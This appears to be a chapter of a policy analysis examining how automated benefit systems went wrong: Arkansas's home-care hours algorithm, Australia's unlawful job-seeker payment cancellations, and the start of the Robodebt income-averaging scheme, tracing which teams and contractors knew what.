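Before 2016, nurses could award as many hours of home care as they thought necessary, up to 56 a week. They used a computerised questionnaire, ArPath, only to establish who was eligible. Federal officials approved the ARChoices programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The department chose a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which turned the ArPath answers into hours. State officials also argued that the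 nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, though recipients pointed out that there was no evidence of this.

### How answers became hours

A nurse still visited each year and entered the answers to 286 questions, on topics from mental health to help with eating, according to a news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Lecher (2018) reported in The Verge article *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that only about 60 of these items affected the person's hours of home care. The algorithm, which takes up about 20 printed pages, scored those items and followed a flowchart to place the person in a group with a standard number of hours.

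The researchers' method set how much care each group received relative to the others, so one group might receive two or three times as much as another. The state decided how many hours to put into the formula. A person could therefore lose care because the software had put her in the wrong group or because the state had assigned too few hours to the right one, and she could not tell which from her new total.

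Small differences in the answers could move someone between groups. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on any of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. Suppose a nurse gives a man a 4 one year for the help he needs to get out of bed. The next year another nurse sees him on a good day and gives him a 3. He loses 45 hours of care a month, or an hour and a half a day, although his condition is the same and both scores were reasonable.

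Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who began developing these algorithms in the 1980s, answered that there are always people at the margin of such a system. He is right that any system that sorts people into groups needs boundaries. Fries also said he recommends letting people adjust the results and phasing in cuts, but that Arkansas officials did not listen.

Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who represented the recipients, found that one assessor had recorded no foot problems for a person because the person was an amputee. De Liban also said that people whose condition had not changed received very different scores, and that catching pneumonia could reduce someone's hours by moving them to another group. Fries disputed both claims, saying that studies suggest such variation is rare and that the algorithm accounts for a new illness.

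### Who knew what

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had received 56 hours of home care a week for years. In 2016 an assessor asked the usual questions, typed in the answers and told her she would now get 32. Dobbs protested, but by her account neither she nor the assessor quite understood what was happening. De Liban said the nurses who did the assessments told people, "It's not me; it's the computer." They could judge a patient's needs, but they could not see which answers had reduced the hours or, like the Australian assessors, change the total.

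The department's managers were responsible for the rule and the number of hours. Yet De Liban found during the litigation that they had not projected the size of the cuts and had nobody on staff who could explain the system, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). De Liban was the department's opponent in court, so his account needs corroboration, and the trial provided some.

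Fries knew the grouping method thoroughly, but his organisation, interRAI, did not run it for the state. It licenses its methods to software companies for a small royalty. The Center for Information Management, the company that implemented the method in Arkansas, knew its own code but did not realise it was running the wrong version.

### What the trial uncovered

Legal Aid sued the department's director in federal court in May 2016 on behalf of two recipients. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, faced a cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, faced a cut from 46 to 35. Ledgerwood soon won an administrative appeal because the department had not adequately explained its decision in writing, and he left the case. Jacobs's son dropped her appeal so that the lawsuit could continue.

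At the trial in October, De Liban asked Fries whether he could use someone's assessment to sort them into a category himself. Fries said he could, given a little time, and looked over Jacobs's numbers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the department would restore her hours. The department had defended the cut for months, apparently without anyone on its side repeating the calculation.

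The company had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. Douglas Zimmer, the company's president, called the cerebral palsy problem "an error on our part". On diabetes, he said the company had believed it was doing things the right way, and New York used the same version.

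Fries later reported to the state that the diabetes omission had negatively affected about 19% of the program's 8,000 beneficiaries, or roughly 1,500 people. He refused to call it an error. He thought the choice between the two versions was very marginal, although he judged the one that counted diabetes a slightly better match for Arkansas. But if both versions were defensible, choosing between them was a policy decision, and a software company had made it by accident, whereas the designers of the Dutch student-finance system knew they were interpreting a statute.

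Ordinary appeals were a poor way to find such faults. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural grounds. If the diabetes omission was as common among people who appealed as among everyone else, it had reduced the hours of about 37 of the 196. An appeals officer who checks only that the nurse asked the questions and that the computer produced the number will miss a fault in the program.

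Lecher also saw internal emails in which officials discussed the cerebral palsy error and suggested that people who had not appealed had waived their right to contest the cut. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software problem that the department itself had missed. One official eventually wrote that compensating these people "feels like the right thing to do".

### What the courts ordered

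The courts never decided whether the algorithm gave people the right amount of care. The docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) shows that Judge D. P. Marshall declined in July 2016 to stop the state from using ArPath. His judgment after the trial, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), found for Jacobs on notice because the department had not adequately explained the cut. Jacobs, who died eleven days after the ruling, aged 90, lost her claim that the department lacked ascertainable standards, meaning standards that people can find out and hold it to. The department could therefore continue to use the algorithm if it explained the results better.

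The department then began giving people lists of the assessment items that had changed from one year to the next, and it resumed using the algorithm. The lists gave recipients some understanding of their own cases. But they could not expose the cerebral palsy fault, because the program would calculate the wrong hours even if a nurse answered every question correctly.

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued the department in state court over how it had adopted the rule. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they said the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone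 until it had properly adopted a rule.

The department proposed an emergency rule, and legislators approved it the same week (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). Griffen held the department in contempt. The state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding and held that the department had adopted the rule properly (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019).

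By then the state could not easily return to the nurses' judgement. A federal Medicaid official wrote that her agency had not approved any alternative to the algorithm and would not approve a subjective method such as professional discretion (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*). State legislators were unhappy too, and one told recipients at a hearing that RUGs was "not the system we want", but the panel backed the rules (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*).

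In 2019 Arkansas introduced a less complex system, but it classified 30% of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyers. After another lawsuit, the department agreed in 2023 to pay $460,000 and to assume that anyone who appeals on time wants their care to continue during the appeal, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023). It also agreed to meet Legal Aid at least quarterly and report the number of timely appeals.

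### Why it took a lawsuit

The department owed Jacobs an explanation, but the people who could work one out were employed elsewhere. It had no reason to doubt the software as long as it assumed the company had followed the method. The company believed it had, and Fries did not calculate individual results for Arkansas. A trial brought together Fries, Jacobs's assessment and the state's lawyers, and let De Liban ask questions that someone had to answer. In the opening section's terms, the court was a forum with real powers, but the department had to learn the facts from outsiders before it could account for them.

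Checking the calculation through a lawsuit was expensive. The court ordered the state to pay Legal Aid $83,787 in fees and costs, about half of what Legal Aid had requested. The check also depended on luck. The department later argued that Jacobs would have won her administrative appeal if her son had not dropped it. If she had won, she would have kept her hours, the federal case might have ended there, and the errors could have kept affecting everyone else.

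Similar failures appear in other court records. Gules-Guctas's *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* examined 71 dockets on disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits, and found that results departed from the law when legal requirements were translated incorrectly into program logic. Dockets cannot show how common such faults are, because they include only disputes that somebody was able to bring.

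### The case for buying in expertise

Arkansas still had reasons to use an outside formula rather than write its own. A state with 8,000 people in a program can hardly repeat decades of research on care needs, and Garicano's argument for sharing specialists applies between organisations as well as within them. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 28 states used off-the-shelf assessment tools in 2016. A supplier with many customers can also test its method on far more people than a single state can.

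Idaho built its own budget formula for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, with results at least as bad. When the state introduced the formula around 2011, some people's care budgets fell by as much as 42%. It refused to disclose the calculation, claiming it was a trade secret. Brown and colleagues report that a judge later found Idaho had used a small, unrepresentative dataset, and that the state failed to recalibrate the tool each year although it knew it needed to. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the families, told a US Senate committee that even the people who created the system could not explain its results. Officials who heard appeals said questioning the result was beyond their authority and expertise.

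Owning the formula does not guarantee that an agency understands it. Arkansas had no one who could do for any recipient what Fries did for Jacobs during a break in a trial. The algorithm was only 20 pages long, so one trained analyst could have made up twenty test patients, some with diabetes and some with cerebral palsy, sorted them into groups by hand, and checked whether the software sorted them the same way. The analyst would still have needed the correct version of the method and permission to test the program, both of which an agency has to secure in the contract.

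A badly chosen contract can also put an agency in conflict with the law. Idaho later considered buying an assessment tool whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual, and asked a court for permission to follow this policy. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled the policy unconstitutional, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023). She wrote that keeping the manual from people throughout the process, including during appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process".

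### What federal agencies must now ask of vendors

In April 2025, the White House budget office gave federal agencies more detailed instructions in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The instructions apply to contracts for AI systems that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to renewals from about the same date.

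The firmest requirements concern testing. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate a system regularly, and vendors must give the agency enough access and time for an independent evaluation. The agency must use its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. If the vendor does the testing, the agency must ask for results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Contracts must also protect the agency from depending on one vendor, for example through knowledge transfer or rights to the code and models produced under the contract.

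Vought is less strict about documentation. He encourages agencies, where appropriate, to prioritize obtaining documents that help them explain a system's output and track its performance. But agencies must tell vendors of "high-impact" systems what documentation they will reasonably require. These systems include those that serve as the main basis for decisions about access to critical government services.

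The Arkansas errors show why documentation matters as much as testing. A test on the department's own cases could have caught the cerebral palsy fault if someone knew the right answers. The diabetes omission would have been harder to catch because the software might have followed its version of the method correctly. To find the omission, the department needed a document stating which version the software was supposed to use, and someone who could understand that document. M-25-22 tells agencies to bring together officials with different expertise for each purchase, but the right to inspect a system is of little use later if nobody on the staff knows how to inspect it.

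The memorandum appears to have remained in force into 2026, since the US contact point added it to the OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026) entry in an international policy database on 6 May. It would not have helped Jacobs, because it binds only federal agencies and a state department bought the software that cut her hours. Its definition of AI might also exclude a fixed flowchart such as RUGs. States are buying more of this technology. Axios reported in June 2026 that some were using AI to help check eligibility, ahead of stricter work requirements and more frequent recertification in Medicaid and food assistance in 2027. M-25-22 leaves the terms of those contracts to the states.

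## Job-seeker penalties in Australia and the teams that relied on each other

Between April 2022 and July 2024, the Australian government unlawfully cancelled the income support of 964 unemployed people. Parliament had given officials the power to spare someone this penalty, but the software cancelled the payment before they could use it and gave them no way to enter the decision. The aged-care assessors had the opposite problem, an override on their screens that they had no authority to use. In the job-seeker case, the policy staff, lawyers and programmers all worked for one department, which had itself asked for the change in the law, whereas in Arkansas a contractor had held the missing knowledge.

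### Demerits, zones and penalties

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. It makes income support conditional on "mutual obligations", such as agreeing to a job plan, applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) owns the policy and the software. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Contracted employment service providers write most people's job plans, record missed obligations and can suspend payments. These providers receive A$1.2 billion a year, according to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025).

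The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how a missed appointment can lead to a cancelled payment. All job seekers start in the Green Zone. A failure to meet a requirement without a valid reason earns a demerit and moves the person into the Warning Zone. People who collect five demerits, and whom officials judge capable of meeting their requirements, enter the Penalty Zone, where further failures cost them money. They return to the Green Zone after three months without a failure.

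| Point reached | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Missed task, no valid reason | Provider | One demerit |
| Third demerit | Provider | Interview about whether the person can meet the requirements |
| Fifth demerit | Services Australia | Second assessment of capability, then the Penalty Zone if the person is found capable |
| First failure in the Penalty Zone | Services Australia | Loss of one week's payment |
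| Second failure | Services Australia | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Third failure | Services Australia | Cancellation, four weeks without payment and a new application |

When the Ombudsman reported, the main unemployment payment started at A$715.10 a fortnight for someone with a partner, so a cancellation cost a job seeker at least A$1,430. The poverty line for a single adult was A$978 a fortnight, by the estimate he used.

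Cancellation is rare compared with the milder measures. About 641,000 people a month had mutual obligations in late 2024, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), and roughly 195,000 had a payment suspended during that quarter. A suspension ends when the person gives a valid reason or does what the provider asks.

### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 sets two conditions for cancelling a payment. The official must be satisfied that the person has persistently failed to meet obligations, and the person must not have shown a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. Under the old wording, the Secretary who heads the department, or an official acting for the Secretary, "must" impose the penalty if both conditions held. An amending Act that took effect on 8 April 2022 kept both conditions but replaced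 "must" with "may".

An official who finds no reasonable excuse has to cancel the payment under "must", but under "may" still has to decide whether cancellation is the right response for this person. The explanatory memorandum, which tells parliament what a bill is meant to do, said officials could choose not to impose a penalty where it "will have no practical effect or is otherwise not the appropriate response". One example was a person who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. If he had simply overslept, he would have no reasonable excuse, but taking away a month's income would achieve very little.

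Programmers had built the software for a law under which payments "must" be cancelled. As soon as an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the software cancelled the payment. This was lawful until April 2022, because the law left nothing more to decide. After that, the law required a further decision before cancellation, but the software skipped it. An official who wanted to spare the man who overslept would apparently have had to record an excuse he did not have.

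The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the officials never considered whether to use the new discretion. They had little reason to, since the two agencies had changed one legal instrument but not their other policies and procedures. A Services Australia official had spoken to the man about his failure and might have known a good deal about his circumstances. But she lacked legal understanding, because nobody had told her that the law now required her to make a second decision.

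A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful payment cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people, some of whom lost their payment more than once. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the provider service. The records of 24% of those affected showed a vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or a recent traumatic separation.

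Many of these people would have kept their payments if an official had weighed such facts. DEWR later reviewed the cancellations and decided to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964.

### What each team thought the other knew

Services Australia sometimes cancelled a payment, accepted the person's excuse soon afterwards and immediately restored the money. DEWR's policy team wanted the law to better support this practice and nothing else to change. The department's legal team drafted the amendment as the policy team instructed.

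In 2025 DEWR explained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman why neither team had noticed the conflict with the software. The policy team "thought legal [team] understood how processes, which included automation, operated", and the legal team thought the policy team understood the implications of the wording. DEWR therefore did not consider the amendment's legal effect on automated cancellations. It also said the amendment had never been meant to support automated decisions.

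If this account is right, the policy team knew that the software cancelled payments without any further step, and the legal team knew that the new wording did not support automated decisions. Either team could have exposed the problem by telling the other what it knew.

DEWR's account warrants some caution because it came about four years after the drafting, it divides the blame evenly between two teams, and the department produced no evidence of its consultation procedures. But the admission is also embarrassing for the department, which makes it easier to believe.

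Anderson faulted the policy team for not fully briefing the lawyers on such a complicated system, and the lawyers for not asking questions once they saw how broad the new discretion was. Garicano's model of referral has no remedy for this kind of failure, in which two groups of specialists each believed the other had dealt with the matter, so neither referred it to anyone.

Both teams believed the amendment would change nothing in practice, and that belief probably did as much damage. The explanatory memorandum said the same, but it also described a wide new flexibility to withhold penalties. Anyone who accepted that nothing would change had no reason to work out what this flexibility would require of the software.

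### The question Services Australia asked

DEWR consulted Services Australia in the month before the bill reached parliament on 27 May 2021. One email enclosed a draft and described the move from "must" to "may" as adding flexibility. It said DEWR did not at that stage want to change how policies or processes operated.

On 23 April Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" so it could confirm the effect, and said it was "critically important" for the two agencies to meet. They met four days later. In a follow-up email DEWR repeated that the bill was meant to support existing processes and said it would not change the published guide for officials. It also said it understood that nobody had identified any effects on Services Australia, and offered to reassess if any emerged.

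Services Australia raised no further concerns. It could not show the Commonwealth Ombudsman any record of how it had considered the change or why it no longer had concerns. The Ombudsman concluded that the agency should have examined the amendment more closely and that it seemed to have accepted DEWR's view.

That criticism is fair, but Services Australia had at least identified the right word and asked the right department about it a month before the bill was introduced. DEWR replied by explaining what it intended, but to settle the matter, someone had to say what the software would do when an official decided not to cancel. Services Australia could have sought independent legal advice, as Anderson suggested, though an agency is less likely to pay for a second opinion when the department that wrote the law and runs the software says nothing will change.

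The amendment was also a small part of a large bill that staff prepared quickly. DEWR said it had consulted other agencies, including the Attorney-General's Department, but gave Anderson no evidence of this. Those agencies could not have spotted the conflict unless DEWR had told them that the software cancelled payments automatically.

### An error the IT team had already found

In April 2020, a year before these emails, DEWR's IT team found that the software was keeping some people in the Penalty Zone for too long. The fault had existed since the framework began in July 2018. A second fault with the same effect followed policy changes in December 2020. Together, the two faults affected an estimated 1,165 people.

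Neither fault was related to the new discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman mentioned the first because it made the policy team's assumptions in 2021 harder to excuse. By then the department had evidence that its software could deviate from its policy for nearly two years without anyone noticing.

In July 2023, staff checking the program found wrong penalties caused by both faults. A later review by the consulting firm Deloitte dates the discovery of the faults to that month, but the IT team had known about the first one since 2020. The department released repairs in August and September 2023, more than three years after the IT team's finding. Most likely, that finding did not reach the staff who were checking penalties, or they did not see what it meant for job seekers.

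The repairs caused a third fault, which staff found in February 2024. It led to 99 wrongful penalties against 73 people. Finding a fourth fault took compliance and IT staff working together. In May 2024 they compared the written rules with what the software did and found that since 2018 it had moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they could meet their requirements.

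### Why the quality checks missed it

Both agencies checked their work but assumed in doing so that the software complied with the law. DEWR reviewed demerits, trained providers and tested each new release of the software. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the reviews and training dealt mainly with the content of decisions, while the tests checked whether the software followed the department's business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from. Under those rules, a third failure without an excuse still led to cancellation, so software that cancelled the payment passed the test.

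Services Australia's quality system included checks on whether decisions had support in legislation. But its staff believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so a checker had no reason to mark such a decision as wrong. A separate team, set up in October 2021, investigated cases where a customer had suffered serious harm. It looked for signs of poor administration, and a cancellation that followed the approved procedure would not have shown any. Services Australia's agreement with DEWR required it only to send case studies of penalties when asked.

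A single test case could have exposed the error. A tester could have tried to enter an official's decision to spare a person who had no excuse, and she would have found within minutes that she couldn't. But to think of this test, she would have had to read section 42AF(2) as well as the business rules, and nobody had that task.

The amending Act also required the Secretary to issue a safeguard called the Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted the framework during 2022 and 2023, then deferred it after the royal commission on Robodebt to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The framework had still not been issued by August 2025. Anderson replied that the Secretary could have made the rules and revised them later. The rules would have required quality checks on the design of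 automated processes, which might have reduced the risk. However, checkers who compared the design with the business rules would have missed this error too.

### Twenty-one months from warning to letters

Outside lawyers found the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The dates below come from the two Ombudsman reports.

| Date | What happened | Approximate months since the warning |
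|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | External lawyers warn DEWR that cancellations may be unlawful | 0 |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice | 1.5 |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice | 6 |
| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary pauses these cancellations without announcing it | 10 |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice | 12 |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR officials brief the Ombudsman | 14 |
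| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary announces the pause | 17 |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR starts contacting the people affected | 21 |

In September 2023, DEWR had only been told of a risk, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman did not say that it should certainly have stopped then. But the draft advice made the risk highly certain, and he thought DEWR should then have acted well before July. In his view, the department had left job seekers to bear the risk instead of bearing it itself.

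If cancellations were steady at about 36 a month, about 140 took place between the draft advice and the pause, and about 360 after the first warning. A department can reasonably want firm advice before it stops enforcing a penalty that parliament has approved, but that argument is weaker here because parliament had made the penalty optional. A Secretary who "may" cancel a payment probably breaches no duty by pausing cancellations for a few months while lawyers finish their work.

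Stopping the software also proved difficult. On 24 September 2024 a DEWR official paused another type of cancellation, under section 42AM, for people who had not reconnected with their provider within four weeks. The software had been giving them two days too few. Despite the pause, a further 45 people, who are not among the 964, lost their payments, which DEWR attributed to errors in its internal processes. The problem with section 42AM may be much larger. The second Ombudsman report cites a Guardian headline about an analysis that put the number of people with unlawfully cancelled payments above 300,000, but the Ombudsman did not test that figure.

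The agencies were also slow to update their letters and guidelines after the pause. Services Australia's letters still warned people in February 2025 that their next failure could lead to cancellation, seven months after the Secretary had ruled this out. DEWR did not publish revised guidelines for providers until June 2025, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

### What Deloitte found in the software

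DEWR hired Deloitte to examine the framework between December 2024 and June 2025. Deloitte's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* found no evidence that the software had ever let officials exercise discretion, or that anyone had switched such a function off. Officials therefore needed a new function after the 2022 amendment, rather than a repair to one the amendment had broken, and DEWR had not asked its programmers to build it.

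The system had a rules engine, a component meant to keep the policy rules in one place where staff could change them. Programmers had often bypassed it and written fixes directly into the code, leaving thousands of lines that duplicated or contradicted each other. DEWR had no full register of design decisions and no traceability map, a document that links each legal requirement to the business rule and code that implement it. Any change therefore required manual work across several databases. Deloitte partly blamed the lack of a dedicated maintenance budget.

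The business rules did not accurately represent the program's legal and policy rules. They mixed policy requirements with instructions that only kept the software running, so a lawyer who asked to see them in 2021 would have struggled to tell which ones carried out the Act. Deloitte's reviewers interviewed technical, policy and assurance staff but still had only a limited view of the older code and could not find full documentation of how the system reached its decisions.

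Deloitte judged that two of the three incidents DEWR had called "IT defects" were design mistakes, not programming errors. The code did what its designers had specified in 2018, but they had translated the policy wrongly. This made the reviewers more confident that the software was stable, but less confident that its results were right. Programmers cannot find such a fault only by looking for bugs, because they also need to know what the policy was supposed to achieve.

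Deloitte called the governance "disjointed and reactive". DEWR had no central function responsible for tracking the combined effect of policy and software changes from beginning to end. It also did not adequately apply the usual "three lines of defence", in which the staff who run a program check their own work, a separate risk team checks them, and auditors check both. These gaps made it harder for the department to justify an individual decision to the Ombudsman, a tribunal or a court.

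The review concluded that it could not give assurance about the system's decisions. It still argued against suspending the whole framework, because known defects had harmed only 1,326 people in five years. It put the detected error rate at under 0.01%, compared with 5% to 6.5% for manual data processing.

This comparison is far too favorable to the software. The 1,326 people are about 0.2% of the 640,000 whose cases the system handled in an average month. Deloitte appears to have arrived at a rate below 0.01% by counting every person again each month for five years. That gives 38.4 million cases (640,000 × 60), most of which involved no penalty. The total of 1,326 also leaves out the unlawful cancellations. Among cancellations for persistent failures between April 2022 and July 2024, the error rate was 100%. The human error rate is based partly on research into spreadsheet mistakes, which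 is weak evidence of how often an official would misjudge a person's circumstances.

The review also had quality problems. On 3 October 2025, DEWR published a new version of the final report that removed more than a dozen errors, according to Region, a news site. In a letter to the Secretary eleven days later, Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records another correction on 3 February 2026, which produced the current version. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) says the corrections concerned citations, the summary of a court case and readability, and did not affect its findings. That last claim is plausible for findings drawn from the code and staff interviews, but the comparison with human error depends more on the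 literature and deserves less trust.

### What officials would need to know before using discretion

Anderson's second report, published in December 2025, makes the problem look harder to solve. If DEWR adds a screen prompting the official to consider whether cancellation is appropriate, the official will need to know about the person's life, and much of that information should come from the provider. Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, watched recorded interviews and found that providers' background notes were minimal and generic. In the cases he reviewed, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves to an official they had never met.

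Services Australia assessed the capability of 3,820 people between July and September 2024 and found that 51% could not meet the requirements in their job plans. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason for the finding was information the person had not disclosed before. More than a thousand people assessed in those three months had therefore received five demerits from providers who had not recorded, and perhaps did not know, why they could not comply.

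Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia also investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them after talking to the person. Illness and confusion about the requirement each accounted for about a fifth of the rejections. These figures suggest that officials did useful work in judging excuses, which the software let them do. But people in the Penalty Zone had their payments suspended as soon as a provider reported a failure, so thousands of people with good reasons went without money while they explained themselves.

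DEWR learned little from these reversals. Anderson could not establish how it used the overturn rates, and the department could not tell him the outcomes of complaints about providers. It first told him that it had built an application to flag suspicious patterns, such as appointments that providers entered after the fact to apply a demerit, but later said the application was unfinished. DEWR owned the policy for a system with 41 providers at 1,486 sites, yet it did not reliably know what its own monitoring tools could do.

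He also called the compensation process unfair. By December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,964 between them, an average of about A$1,445, or close to four weeks of the basic payment. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid penalty fees had to make a separate claim and find evidence that might be three years old. DEWR's first letter did not say when or why the cancellation had happened.

### The agencies' response

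DEWR accepted all seven recommendations of the first report and acknowledged that its governance was "fragmented across legal, policy and operations". In the *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR Secretary Natalie James promised not to resume reductions or cancellations until the department could clearly demonstrate that the process was lawful. Services Australia accepted the five recommendations that concerned it. After the second report, DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned the department in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

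In an internal briefing, DEWR noted that the Ombudsman and Deloitte had raised common themes, including traceability, discretion, assurance and training. It gave a taskforce the job of combining their recommendations and "bringing the TCF into lawful administration", conceding that this had yet to happen.

In December 2025 DEWR was still holding back cancellations by hand. Suspensions continued, and ACOSS counted a million over the previous year. The government then announced A$44 million to fix known problems, largely for human decision-makers who would consider individual circumstances, as The Point (2026) reported in January. More officials will help only if the provider's notes contain information about the person, or if the officials have time to find it themselves.

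### Would the remedies have worked in 2021?

Three of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's recommendations deal with how the error arose and persisted. He recommended giving staff a "placemat", a short guide to roles, whenever they begin drafting legislation. It would state who must consult on automated systems and ensure that the systems comply with administrative law. He also recommended annual training in administrative law and ongoing checks that the framework follows the law.

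The guide to roles would have reached the right people at the right time and made someone responsible for raising automation. But the policy team and the lawyers already had roles in 2021, and each believed it had performed its own. A team can record that it consulted its colleagues while wrongly believing that they understand the software. Services Australia's plan goes further, with a protocol between the two agencies that includes agreed consultation points and covers the effects of automation. Even then, consultation helps only if someone asks the right question, as the meeting of 27 April 2021 showed.

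The training is for staff who make delegated decisions or work on decision-making policy. It could help frontline officials catch errors in the software. An official who knows that "may" requires a separate decision would notice on her first case that the software gave her no chance to make one. In 2022, however, both agencies believed that the amendment changed nothing, so their trainers would probably have taught the old procedure. The training also does not help DEWR's lawyers, who knew the law but not what happened after an official recorded a failure. None of the seven recommendations calls for teaching lawyers how the software works.

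Continuing assurance is the most promising of the three, provided that the checkers start from the Act. If they start from the business rules, they will repeat the tests that the software passed for more than two years. Starting from the Act requires the traceability map that DEWR lacked. With that map, a lawyer changing "must" to "may" could have looked up section 42AF(2), found the rule that cancelled payments automatically, and seen that it had to change. Mapping years of undocumented fixes will be slow and expensive, but it would let each team check what it now has to assume about the other.

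Deloitte recommended that policy, legal and technical authorities all assess any planned change to the system. That would bring together the people who failed to talk in 2021, but nobody planned to change the software that year, so there would have been no assessment. The assessment should start with the bill, before parliament votes. The policy team could write down what the software does at each step of the section being amended, the lawyers could mark every step that the new wording affects, and Services Australia could try to enter the case of the man who overslept.

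## Robodebt and the staff who saw its error

In the job-seeker case, the software had been cancelling payments unlawfully for well over a year before anyone compared it with the law. Officials compared Robodebt with the law before it began. In late 2014, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) wanted to run a debt-recovery scheme. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy, warned in writing that the scheme's method might not be consistent with social security law. DHS ran the scheme anyway, under several names, from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*.

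Catherine Holmes, a retired judge, led a Royal Commission into the scheme and reported in July 2023. Her overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), is the main source for how the scheme worked and who knew about its faults.

### How averaging turned a year's pay into a debt

Australian income support is based on a recipient's earnings in each fortnight, and earnings above a certain amount reduce the benefit. Recipients reported their earnings to DHS, while employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over a longer period, often a whole financial year.

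DHS had compared the two sets of figures for years. Each year, its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the person, and asked the employer for details if necessary. Under Robodebt, DHS planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, most without an officer. If someone did not respond, or simply agreed that the employer's total was right, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, a method called income averaging.

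Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, for a total of A$13,000. She then loses her job, receives benefits from January to June, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$13,000 in the financial year, which runs from July to June. The software divides A$13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

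The software then applied the benefit rule to each fortnight in which she received a payment. If T is the amount she can earn before her benefit falls, and r is the benefit she loses for each dollar above T, her supposed overpayment is:

13 × r × (500 − T)

With invented values of A$100 for T and 0.5 for r, the software calculates that she owes A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. A 10% penalty, which DHS called a recovery fee, adds A$260, although she actually owes nothing. The software also understates her earnings from July to December, but this does not reduce the calculated debt because she received no benefits then.

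Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight of the period their employer declares. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students were especially unlikely to have them, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

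The woman could have disproved the debt with payslips, but DHS was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, and its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted DHS. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online version of the scheme.

### Doubts on record before the launch

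Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, listed the internal warnings that Holmes had documented. The earliest came in 2014 from Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, who was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Her director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt he had too little time to act on them.

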